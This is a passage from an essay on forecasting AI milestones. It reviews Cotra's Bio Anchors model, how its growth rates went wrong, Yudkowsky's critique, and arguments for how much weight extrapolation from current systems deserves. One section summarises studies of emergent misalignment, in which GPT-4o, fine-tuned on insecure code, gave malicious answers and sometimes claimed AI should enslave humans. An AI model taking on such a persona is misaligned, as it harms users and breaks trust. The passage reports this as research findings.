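N should usually be a broad distribution. It might be based on how long other hard technical problems have taken to solve, as in Steinhardt's rough estimate of 35 years. In the worked example, suppose u is 20% and N gives a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2029, 20% by 2032 and 30% by 2036. The median of the mixture that favours E then moves from 2030.4 to 2031.4, and the chance that the milestone comes after 2036 rises from 27% to 35%.

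This N makes the forecast later, but a different N could make it earlier. A forecaster with no idea what N should be can still give a range. With u at 20%, the probability by 2036 is between 59% (if N gives no chance by then) and 79% (if N makes it certain by then).

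## What happened to the 2020 forecast that averaged models based on the brain and evolution?

The model that got half the weight in Epoch AI's review was Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called "Bio Anchors". It is a mixture of models, probably the best-known one in AI forecasting. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. It combined six estimates of how much computation it would take to train a *transformative* AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its median forecast for such an AI was the early 2050s. By early 2026, most people who discuss these dates expected one between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

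### Six estimates of one number

The number in question is how many arithmetic operations researchers would have needed to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020.

Three of the estimates scale up the neural networks of that time. Cotra starts from the brain's 10^15 or so operations per second and raises this tenfold, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. In the largest networks of 2020, the number of operations grew roughly in line with the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a network. A network running at 10^16 operations per second would therefore have about 3×10^14 parameters. Larger networks also need more training examples, so the total is

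training computation = F · H · K · P^α

F is the number of operations per second of the network's experience, P is the number of parameters, and K · P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience the network needs before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. A network learning to predict the next word gets that signal almost immediately, while one learning to master an unfamiliar job might need months of experience for each example.

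Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for the horizon H, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split it into three ranges, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. Moving up one range multiplies the median horizon by about a thousand and the median computation by about three thousand.

The other three estimates rest more directly on biology. For the *lifetime* hypothesis, Cotra, like Erdil, starts with the 10^24 operations of a human upbringing, then multiplies by about a thousand because machines learn less efficiently than children. For the *evolution* hypothesis, she adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She treats the animals alive at any time as 10^21 nematode worms, which together perform about 10^25 operations per second, and multiplies that rate by about 10^16 seconds.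 The *genome* hypothesis assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but with a horizon of years. The reasoning is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build brains, and there are far fewer of these than possible brains.

| Hypothesis | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
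| Genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

Bio Anchors gives 65% of its weight to the three hypotheses that scale up existing networks, and only 25% to the three named after a lifetime, the genome and evolution. So most of the forecast combines one fact about the brain, its speed, with measured trends in machine learning, even though people cite it as the standard example of reasoning from the brain.

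### Where the weights came from

Cotra says that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. But she also used existing systems to rule things out.

The most expensive training run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It took about 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. If that much computation, or a little more, were enough for transformative AI, some company would surely have built it. Cotra therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10^23 operations and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. The lifetime hypothesis also fits badly with how much data neural networks need. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar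 trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play.

She tested the genome hypothesis on mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training, researchers could have trained a network to learn a new video game as quickly as a person does for about $2 million. They had tried to build such networks and failed.

Cotra first set probabilities for the hypotheses that require the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that the computation of evolution or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon estimate or less would be. She then divided the 80% among the hypotheses that require no more than the long-horizon estimate. The last 10% covers requirements larger than evolution's, and in those cases she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

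### From a requirement to a date

The rest of the model estimates when someone could afford the training run. Hadshar lists the main assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. The price of computation halves every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years until its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra also limited the total gain from better algorithms, to a factor of a thousand for the medium-horizon hypothesis.

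For example, the medium-horizon median of 3×10^34 operations would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. By 2040, better algorithms would have halved the number of operations needed ten times, reaching the limit, and the price of computation would have halved eight times. The run would then cost about $1.2 trillion, while a company would be willing to spend about $180 billion. By 2045, two more halvings of the price would bring the cost down to about $290 billion, which is under the 1% ceiling. The full model gives a slightly later date than this rough calculation because the gains tail off as they approach their limits.

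With all the hypotheses included, the probability reached 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra's own overall median was 2050. When she ran the model, the median was 2090 with more conservative assumptions and 2040 with more aggressive ones, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

### The growth rate was too low

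Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet say for certain that 2052 was wrong. But forecasters can already check the growth rates, and Alexander did so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), a report card that used Epoch AI's measurements to assess a later version of the model.

Cotra came close on the growth of spending and the price of computation. That was impressive in 2020, when a billion-dollar training run sounded absurd to many people. Her big error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. The measured rate was about 200%, which means efficiency tripled each year.

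Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, on an image-recognition task had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can improve more easily on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between her rate and the measured one. The other 70% arose because the study's rate was also below the measured one. Alexander attributes that part to the choice of task. By 2019 AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and progress is faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the simple improvements. Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

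The factor of three is less certain than it looks, though. MIT FutureTech's *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that some innovations help much more at large scale, so measured progress can look exponential or nonexistent depending on which older algorithm researchers choose for comparison.

The growth of effective compute combines improvements in algorithms and hardware with growth in spending. Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 looks like a mistake, because in the same comparison it is the measured growth of physical computation alone. Cotra's own rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, and Crox also gives 2.5 for the later version, compared with a measured 12.

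If a quantity grows by a constant factor g each year, it takes n ÷ log₁₀ g years to grow by n orders of magnitude. Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to transformative AI at about twelve orders of magnitude.

| Growth per year | Source | Years for 12 orders of magnitude | Years for 2 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Assumed, according to Crox | 30.2 | 5.0 |
| 3.6-fold | Assumed, according to Alexander | 21.6 | 3.6 |
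| 10.7-fold | Measured, according to Alexander | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| 12-fold | Measured, according to Crox | 11.1 | 1.9 |

Counting from 2020, the 2.5-fold rate leads to 2050, about what Cotra forecast, while the 3.6-fold rate leads to 2042. This is another reason to think 2.5 is the right figure for her assumptions. The measured rates lead to 2031 or 2032. Correcting only her rate of algorithmic progress, and keeping her rates for spending and prices, gives about 5.6-fold growth and a date of 2036.

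### Could better weights have fixed it?

Even on Alexander's figures, the error in the growth rate shifts the forecast by ten years, while changing the requirement by two orders of magnitude shifts it by less than four. With the 2.5-fold rate, the growth error shifts it by more than 18 years. Moving all the weight to the short-horizon hypothesis would lower the requirement by three and a half orders of magnitude from the medium-horizon median, which at that rate brings the date forward by only nine years. To reach the early 2030s by changing the weights alone, Cotra would have had to give nearly all the weight to the lifetime hypothesis, to which she gave 5%.

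Smaller changes in the weights have even less effect. If each hypothesis were a single number instead of a wide distribution, the median requirement would fall in the medium-horizon hypothesis, with 35% of the weight below it and 35% above. Someone could move nearly 15 percentage points from the hypotheses above it to those below it without changing the median. Moving slightly more would only shift the median to the genome hypothesis, which is ten times lower. Alexander reports that dropping every hypothesis except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast.

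The other inputs matter much more, as an accidental experiment shows. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) predicted the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model and left the computation requirements and the weights unchanged. The model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The biggest cause was spending, which the superforecasters expected to double only every 8.4 years. They also predicted that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, which was already too low in 2023.

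This is the problem of shared inputs described in the previous section. All six hypotheses used the same forecasts of spending and prices, and similar ones for algorithms. The average therefore included almost no disagreement about growth, although the hypotheses disagreed about the computation required by seventeen orders of magnitude, counting from the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 to evolution's 10^41. In his review, Alexander quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for things like algorithmic progress.

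A second set of weights, over growth rates, would have helped. Suppose the requirement is exactly twelve orders of magnitude away, and a forecaster gives a 75% chance to 2.5-fold growth a year and a 25% chance to 10.7-fold. The median is 2050, as it would be with 2.5-fold growth alone, but the chance of transformative AI by 2032 rises from zero to 25%.

### A revised model, and a revised requirement

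In 2023 Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development. As AI takes over more tasks, it attracts more investment and does more of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster. Alexander says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox says Davidson's original date for AI that could automate the whole economy was 2040, and that the updated model gives about 2030.

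Alexander attributes this shift to Epoch AI's growth figures, but Crox also lowered the estimate of how much computation full automation requires. Davidson had assumed it would take 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. Crox estimated that late-2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then applied Davidson's estimate of how much more computation it takes to go from slight to full automation. The result was 2×10^32 operations, about 5,000 times fewer than Davidson had assumed.

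Crox reports that the new growth rates alone move the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the new requirement alone moves it to 2032. Together they move it to late 2028. The requirement mattered at least as much as growth in this case, because it fell by almost four orders of magnitude. The figure of about 2030 is an average over several scenarios, some of which include a slowdown in growth.

Crox's new requirement also rests on different evidence. Cotra derived hers largely from the brain, whereas Crox started from what existing AI could do and asked how far it still had to go. The 2.5% is a rough guess, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. But forecasters can revise it every year as new systems come out, whereas they won't learn much more about how much computation ancient nematodes did.

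### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Alexander's 2022 review quotes the essay at length.

Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year when computers get 20 watts of power. We can see that this would be silly because we know how differently cells and chips use energy. Comparing the amounts of computation they need seems more reasonable because we know much less about how brains use computation, or how the first human-level AI will use it. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing either amount is no reason to expect them to be close.

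If this is right, averaging can't help, because a weighted average of six numbers that have nothing to do with how people will actually build the AI is irrelevant too. The spread between the numbers would measure only how much the guesses differ.

Yudkowsky also objects to treating algorithmic progress as a steady multiplier on computation. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, a tenfold gain in efficiency usually means that the older method would need ten times as much training computation to reach the same level. Cotra's halving times imply that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 techniques could have matched any 2021 result with 50 times the computation. Yudkowsky argues that they couldn't have, because nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks with many layers. He expected human-level AI to come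 likewise from a method Cotra hadn't imagined, rather than from a more efficient version of the one she had.

Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's date was too late, not merely uncertain. If deep learning would take until the 2050s, people would have decades to find something quicker, and he thought they probably would. A new method could also need more computation than deep learning, as deep learning needed more than earlier researchers had expected. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. He was nearly right about the growth of computing power but much too early about AI.

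The best reply came from Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that most of the criticism is of assumptions Cotra explicitly doesn't make, and he treats the model as one input into his views rather than a complete forecast. He also accepts the comparison with energy. He would want a forecast based on watts if AI had steadily improved as its power use rose, had shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use, and had started to see and recognise speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. All of this was roughly true of computation, so the case for using computation comes from the record of existing systems, which Yudkowsky's argument about two unknown quantities doesn't address.

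The evidence on algorithms is mixed. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, described an experiment with chess programs. With modern algorithms, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner did. Modern hardware would have given an advantage of well over 1,000 times. By this measure, hardware mattered more, and algorithms look like a moderate multiplier. But Christiano added that the comparison changes if the goal is to match the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms basically can't reach that level with any amount of computation. That supports Yudkowsky, because transformative AI would be a new achievement, and a multiplier describes how algorithms reduce the computation needed for old achievements much better than it describes how they make new ones possible.

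### The argument in 2026

In his 2026 review, Alexander partly defends the method. Progress since 2020 came largely from more computation, the scaling laws mostly held, and no new paradigm replaced deep learning. The strange hypotheses at the two extremes cancelled out, leaving a result close to the most plausible hypothesis in the middle. Correcting one or two growth rates would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. Alexander concedes that this might have been luck. He also credits Yudkowsky with predicting the direction of the error. Yudkowsky had said that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it, and the first seems to be happening.

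A critic replied on LessWrong that Alexander was too lenient about the method. Rough estimates work when every step is approximately right. If someone multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of about five. Errors don't cancel this way when one step has no connection to reality. On this view, the nematodes are a reason to distrust the other hypotheses too. The critic imagines an economist whose forecast for next year includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of gifts from aliens. The two might cancel and leave a sensible average, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the economist's other numbers.

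The analogy is not quite fair to Cotra. She used the evolution figure mainly as a near-upper limit, reasoning that engineers should be able to do at least as well as blind search. That doesn't require AI researchers to work anything like evolution, and an upper limit can be valid even if it is absurdly high. The criticism is stronger against the genome hypothesis, which got twice the weight of the lifetime hypothesis even though Cotra thought it unlikely to describe a network that anyone could build soon.

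The two sides also disagree about *test-time computation*, the computation a model uses to work on a problem after training. From around 2024, developers got large improvements by letting models reason at length before answering. The critic notes that each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, while GPT-5 used at most around ten times as much as GPT-4. If AI kept improving quickly anyway, something other than training computation, Cotra's main variable, was driving it, as Yudkowsky had warned.

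Alexander agrees that METR's time horizons began to rise faster around then, but thinks the change was too small to count as a new paradigm and happened in something Cotra wasn't measuring. Another reader defended Cotra by arguing that developers can't keep scaling the length of reasoning as they scaled training. Longer reasoning gave them perhaps two years of progress almost for free, but each answer soon costs more than a person would charge.

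Alexander's point that Cotra wasn't measuring test-time computation supports his opponents' case as much as his own. Her model has no term for it, so a forecaster relying on the model would have missed an important source of progress. But correcting the growth of training computation and algorithms is enough to bring the date to the early 2030s, so this omission probably wasn't the main reason that 2052 came to look too late.

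The corrected date doesn't prove that the method works, either. Alexander's evidence for the date is that it matches what other forecasters now expect, but some of them built on Cotra's model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, remembers going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each number to what he thought was right, and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't just admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit their models to what they already believe.

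## Why give current systems a minimum weight?

Bio Anchors went wrong mainly in its growth rates, the part of the forecast that measurements of existing systems could most easily have corrected. That is a reason to take such measurements seriously, but it doesn't show that they should get a minimum weight, or *floor*, on every question. The four main arguments for a floor apply to different questions.

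### Findings that outlast qualitative change

Steinhardt argues against relying mostly on thought experiments. He says empirical findings often carry over to far more capable systems, even after new abilities emerge, though researchers have to think about which version of a finding will generalise and what might stop it. His three examples from deep learning date from 2022, so they can now be checked against several years of later research.

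The oldest case involves adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a network, which researchers discovered in 2013. By 2022 developers were pretraining networks on large general datasets, and the largest models could pick up a task from a few examples. But as far as Steinhardt knew, adversarial examples still affected every network, and the main partial remedy was still to train networks on them.

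Both claims have held up. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that networks are still far less robust than human vision, and offer a geometric explanation. They took the set of all images that a network confidently labels "cat" and estimated how many independent directions it extends in. For small images made of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060 in a standard network, compared with about ten for real photographs of a class. Because the "cat" set extends in nearly every possible direction, every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network labels "cat". CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, has the same problem. As for the remedy, *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a decade of steady benchmark progress from adversarial training and related methods, along with a series of defences that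 failed against stronger attacks.

Steinhardt's next example is that pretrained networks need fewer labelled examples to learn a specific task. Researchers had shown this for images and text. He bet that it would hold in almost any domain, and that it would continue to hold as networks gained new abilities such as long-term planning, until they needed only a handful of examples.

Robotics is a good test of the bet because it was outside his evidence. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), robots that learned a task from ten demonstrations succeeded 34.5% of the time. Pretraining on 500 hours of first-person recordings raised this to 44.2%, and 5,000 hours raised it to 50.1%. In unfamiliar scenes, five demonstrations plus the 5,000 hours of pretraining worked better than 50 demonstrations alone. *RoboCasa365* (2026) reports that pretraining cut the number of demonstrations needed to roughly a third. The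 pattern also appears in AI agents that analyse data. In *EnvLunch* (2026), agents that hadn't first learned from their environment needed a median of 16 times as many labelled examples to match those that had. However, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, finds that the diversity of the data matters more than its volume.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a single mathematics problem. Its score on a standard set of problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as with training on about 1,200 examples. Some of the gain came from correcting the format of the answers, and the model could already nearly solve the training problem. Encouraging varied output, with no reward for correct answers, added 27 points. So the example taught the model little mathematics, which fits Steinhardt's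 bet that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

His third example was a prediction about how networks behave in situations their training doesn't cover. On a scale from zero (random behaviour) to ten (exactly what the developers intended), he put networks at about eight if their training data is diverse and their accuracy is high. A network that has seen only American streets might ignore the text on a French sign or treat it as a similar American sign, but it won't do something arbitrary. Since only a few generalisations are plausible, he thought even weak signals would be enough to select the right one.

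Later experiments support the claim that there are only a few, but not the score of eight. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, after being trained on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers. Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a security class. The model seems to have learned what sort of character writes insecure code without warning the user.

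Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced emergent misalignment to a few internal features, the most important of which corresponds to a "toxic persona". Training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small set of directions that one model had before the bad training. Blocking them during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

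The evidence that weak signals can steer a network back is less secure. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but a difference in response length largely explained the recovery. Once the experimenters removed that difference, they could push models back and forth repeatedly.

The effect also depends on the model's capability. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models, 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. Researchers who had tested only the weaker models would have concluded that narrow training has narrow effects, which does not hold for the stronger models.

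So two of Steinhardt's three findings have held up well and the third has a mixed record. But he chose the examples himself and doesn't count findings that failed to last.

Deep learning is too young to offer many long extrapolations, so Steinhardt also turns to biology. The phage group, researchers who helped found molecular biology, studied viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest system available. The group discovered restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering, though some biologists had doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. Jacques Monod later studied the bacterium *E. coli* and worked out how genes regulate one another. Most of these findings also hold in humans, who have 30 trillion cells instead of one.

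A reader replied that the phage group already knew a good deal about the organisms they hoped to explain. AI researchers are more like aliens who have never seen the intelligent beings on Earth and study *E. coli* to learn about them. The aliens might infer that these beings reproduce by splitting in two and perceive the world mainly through chemical gradients.

The aliens' research still has value despite the reply, because they would be right about DNA. But they couldn't tell which findings to trust. An explanation like the geometric one for adversarial examples helps with this, because it indicates which future networks should have the same weakness. Researchers who ask about the next two or three years also have a fair idea of what the next systems will be made of. The aliens are more like someone asking about a system several inventions away.

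### Early dates depend on present methods

A new method takes time. Someone has to discover it, and then a company has to develop it and scale it up. If AI reaches a milestone within two or three years, it will almost certainly do so through descendants of present systems. The probability of an early arrival has two parts:

P(early) = P(early, by present methods) + P(early, by a new method)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI reaches a milestone by 2029, and at most a 5% chance that a new method reaches it by then. At least 45 of the 50 percentage points depend on what present methods can do, so this forecaster can't dismiss evidence about present systems. A forecaster who says 2% can't dismiss that evidence either, because they must believe present methods will almost certainly fail to reach the milestone by 2029.

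Christiano made an early version of this argument in 2016, when he was considering what alignment researchers should work on. He used the term *prosaic AGI* for a machine that can replicate human behaviour and is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought the chance that people would build prosaic AGI was more than 10%, and much higher if powerful AI arrived relatively soon. He also expected whatever people actually build to have important similarities to prosaic AGI, since it would probably reuse many of the same techniques. The argument therefore applies to some extent even if powerful AI arrives later.

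*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021) bases its numbers on a thought experiment. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) Kokotajlo imagines that computers become a trillion times faster in 2016 and considers whether researchers would build transformative AI by the end of 2020. A project like AlphaStar could then use 10^35 operations instead of 10^23. Kokotajlo describes five things people might build. One is a version of AlphaStar as large as a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games and the text of the internet. Another is a virtual world in which intelligence evolves. Cotra estimates that this would take 10^41 operations, so to do it with 10^35, the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution.

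Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 90% chance in this scenario, and said he would have given 99% if he had trusted only his own reasoning. Cotra's figures imply about 50%, because 10^35 operations is roughly her median requirement. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who raises that 50% to 80% and otherwise keeps her distribution should move the median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

But nobody expected to have a trillion times more computation soon. In *review of fun with 12 ooms of compute*, an exchange between Kokotajlo and his reviewers, a reviewer compares the argument to describing how to make something for a trillion dollars, and asks why that should change anyone's mind about whether a million dollars would be enough. Kokotajlo replies that someone who has no idea how much steel a local bridge needs can rule out the largest amounts once they learn how much the longest bridge in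 the world took. The probability they had given to those amounts should then spread over all the smaller ones, including the very small.

Another participant uses two coin flips to show why this doesn't always work. If the first coin lands heads, you score one point. If it lands tails, you score two points when the second coin lands heads and three when it lands tails. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out three points, but the chance of one point stays at 50% because it depends only on the first coin. Similarly, if success with a million times more computation depends on a lucky combination of techniques, evidence about success with a trillion times more may not change the chance of success with a million times more.

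Kokotajlo's best answer is that the same methods might succeed at any scale, and nobody knows enough to expect a sharp jump just before twelve orders of magnitude more compute. He thinks someone who gives an 80% chance of success within twelve orders of magnitude should give at least 50% within nine and at least 25% within six.

At the previous section's growth rates of 10.7- to 12-fold a year, effective compute reached six orders of magnitude above its 2020 level around 2026, and transformative AI had not arrived. If we take Kokotajlo's minimum figures as exact and remove the 25%, the chance of success is one in three by nine orders of magnitude, around 2028, and 73% by twelve, in 2031 or 2032. All of this probability comes from scaling up the methods of 2020, with better algorithms counted as extra computation.

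The argument supports a minimum weight only for early dates. Someone who expects a milestone in 2060 and thinks AI methods will change twice before then can consistently give present trends almost no weight. Even for early dates, forecasters need evidence about present systems, but not necessarily a trend line. For example, Kokotajlo reasons from a model of a future system, a brain-sized game player developed from AlphaStar.

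### Weight as insurance

A third argument for a floor depends on how forecasters keep score. Under the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster loses −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose extrapolation gave that outcome a probability of e, a model of a future system gave it m, and the forecaster mixed them with weight w on extrapolation. Then

p = w·e + (1 − w)·m ≥ w·e

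because the second term can't be negative. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−ln p ≤ −ln e − ln w

The mixture's loss therefore never exceeds extrapolation's loss by more than −ln w, however badly the model does. Giving extrapolation weight w adds at most −ln(1 − w) to the loss the forecaster would have had with the model alone. This maximum occurs when extrapolation gave the outcome no probability, so that p is (1 − w)·m.

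| Weight on extrapolation | Largest extra loss compared with extrapolation alone | Largest extra loss compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| One sixth | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| One third | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| One half | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Savings work the same way. Someone who gives a fund manager a sixth of their money will end up with at least a sixth of what they would have had if the manager had invested all of it, whereas giving the manager 1% guarantees them only 1% of that amount.

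These are worst cases, and the differences are smaller when the sources overlap. In the earlier worked example, extrapolation gave a 50% chance by 2029 and the model gave 15%. With a weight of one sixth on extrapolation, the mixture gives 21%. If the milestone arrives by 2029, the forecaster's loss is 1.57, compared with 1.90 using the model alone. If it doesn't, the loss is 0.07 higher than with the model alone.

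In the extreme case where exactly one of the two sources gives the outcome any probability, giving extrapolation a weight of a sixth is better than giving it 1% only if its chance of being right is above about 6%. Strictly, someone who was sure that the chance was 6% should use a weight of 6%. The case for going higher is that few people know such a chance accurately, and setting the weight too low can do far more harm than setting it too high.

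If the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each outcome, the extra loss over a whole series of questions is at most −ln w in total, rather than −ln w per question.

The main objection to this argument is that it supports a minimum weight for every source equally. If extrapolation gets a sixth, models of future systems should get a sixth too, and six such sources would use up all the weight. Taken alone, the argument even supports giving weight to the imaginary economist's prediction of the Second Coming. A forecaster who cares only about the worst case should weight all the sources equally, and would then do better to leave out the silly ones. So a forecaster needs a separate reason to give a particular source a minimum weight.

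The case for a minimum weight also depends on using the logarithmic score, under which the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. The Brier score, another common rule, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, so the loss on a yes-or-no question can't exceed one. A minimum weight protects against complete surprise, and is worth having for someone whom such a surprise would hurt especially badly.

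### Trends that forecasters can check

Forecasters can find out within months whether a trend is holding. METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and within a year a new model's 12-hour horizon gave forecasters a reason to revise it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* forecasts that AI performance will become fairly predictable on most important general measures, "at least when predicting over short time horizons".

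Forecasters who rely on models of future systems have fewer chances to discover a mistake. No result from 2021 could have shown whether transformative AI would need nearly as much computation as evolution did. Some of these models' assumptions are easy to test, but people don't always test them.

One of Kokotajlo's five projects starts from a rough scan of a human brain and searches for a simulation that behaves intelligently. In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had done this for a worm with 302 neurons. Shah estimated that the same search would take about 3×10^17 operations and cost around $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms might be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300. They considered a bet, but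 neither wanted to read the worm research needed to settle it. Kokotajlo still gave the human version a better than even chance of working.

Testing helps only if the forecaster starts with enough weight on extrapolation for the result to matter. Suppose new data are ten times as likely if extrapolation is right as if the model is right. A forecaster who began with 1% on extrapolation moves to 9%, while one who began with a sixth moves to 67%. Someone who began with zero stays at zero whatever the data. So quick feedback is a reason to keep a moderate weight on extrapolation for now, since new data will soon correct a weight that is too high or too low.

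But a method that passes a test over the next year may still be wrong about distant dates. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes more than seven doublings. A year covers fewer than two doublings at seven months each, and three at four months each. A trend that will speed up or slow down in 2029 gives the same forecast for 2027 as one that won't. Checking the trend also doesn't test the forecaster's choice of threshold.

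### How large should the floor be?

For milestones up to about three years away, evidence about current systems should get at least half the weight. This minimum is a judgement, but nearly every way of reaching a milestone that soon uses present methods, and forecasters can correct mistaken trends before the date arrives. Evidence with less than half the weight could still decide a forecast, but it's hard to see what else would deserve more weight than current systems over the next three years.

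For later milestones, up to perhaps 15 years away, the main reason to give current systems a minimum weight is as insurance in case extrapolating from them turns out to be right. Steinhardt's examples make it plausible that some current regularities will last that long, and a weight of a sixth is better than a weight of 1% if extrapolation has more than about a 6% chance of being right. Any weight from a tenth to a fifth is reasonable, since the arithmetic doesn't single out a sixth.

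The arguments support giving current systems a weight of a few percent at most on questions about how an AI far more capable than its operators would behave. On these questions, forecasters are close to the position of the aliens with their *E. coli*. Emergent misalignment, for example, barely appeared in weaker models, which shows how easily an experiment on present systems could mislead forecasters.

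Models of future systems should also get a minimum weight in the middle range, for the same reason. If each approach gets a minimum of 10% to 20%, between 60% and 80% of the weight is still open to argument.

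## Why might someone give current systems little weight?

The usual reason for giving current systems little weight is that they can't yet do the tasks being forecast. Erdil makes this case in a March 2025 essay, while accepting that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already does passably. For tasks that AI does very badly or not at all, Erdil thinks forecasters do much better to start from how hard the task is, meaning how much computation, data and feedback a machine would need to learn it. Erdil also expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks that it can't yet do, so a forecaster who only extends present abilities would miss most of that value.

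Benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines, so a straight line through current systems' scores is a poor guide to when AI will reach 100%. Erdil's examples in 2025 were robotics and remote office work. Neither had a good benchmark, and the systems of the time would have scored close to zero on one. A straight line through such scores might not reach 100% for decades or even centuries.

### Forecasts that assumed more of the same

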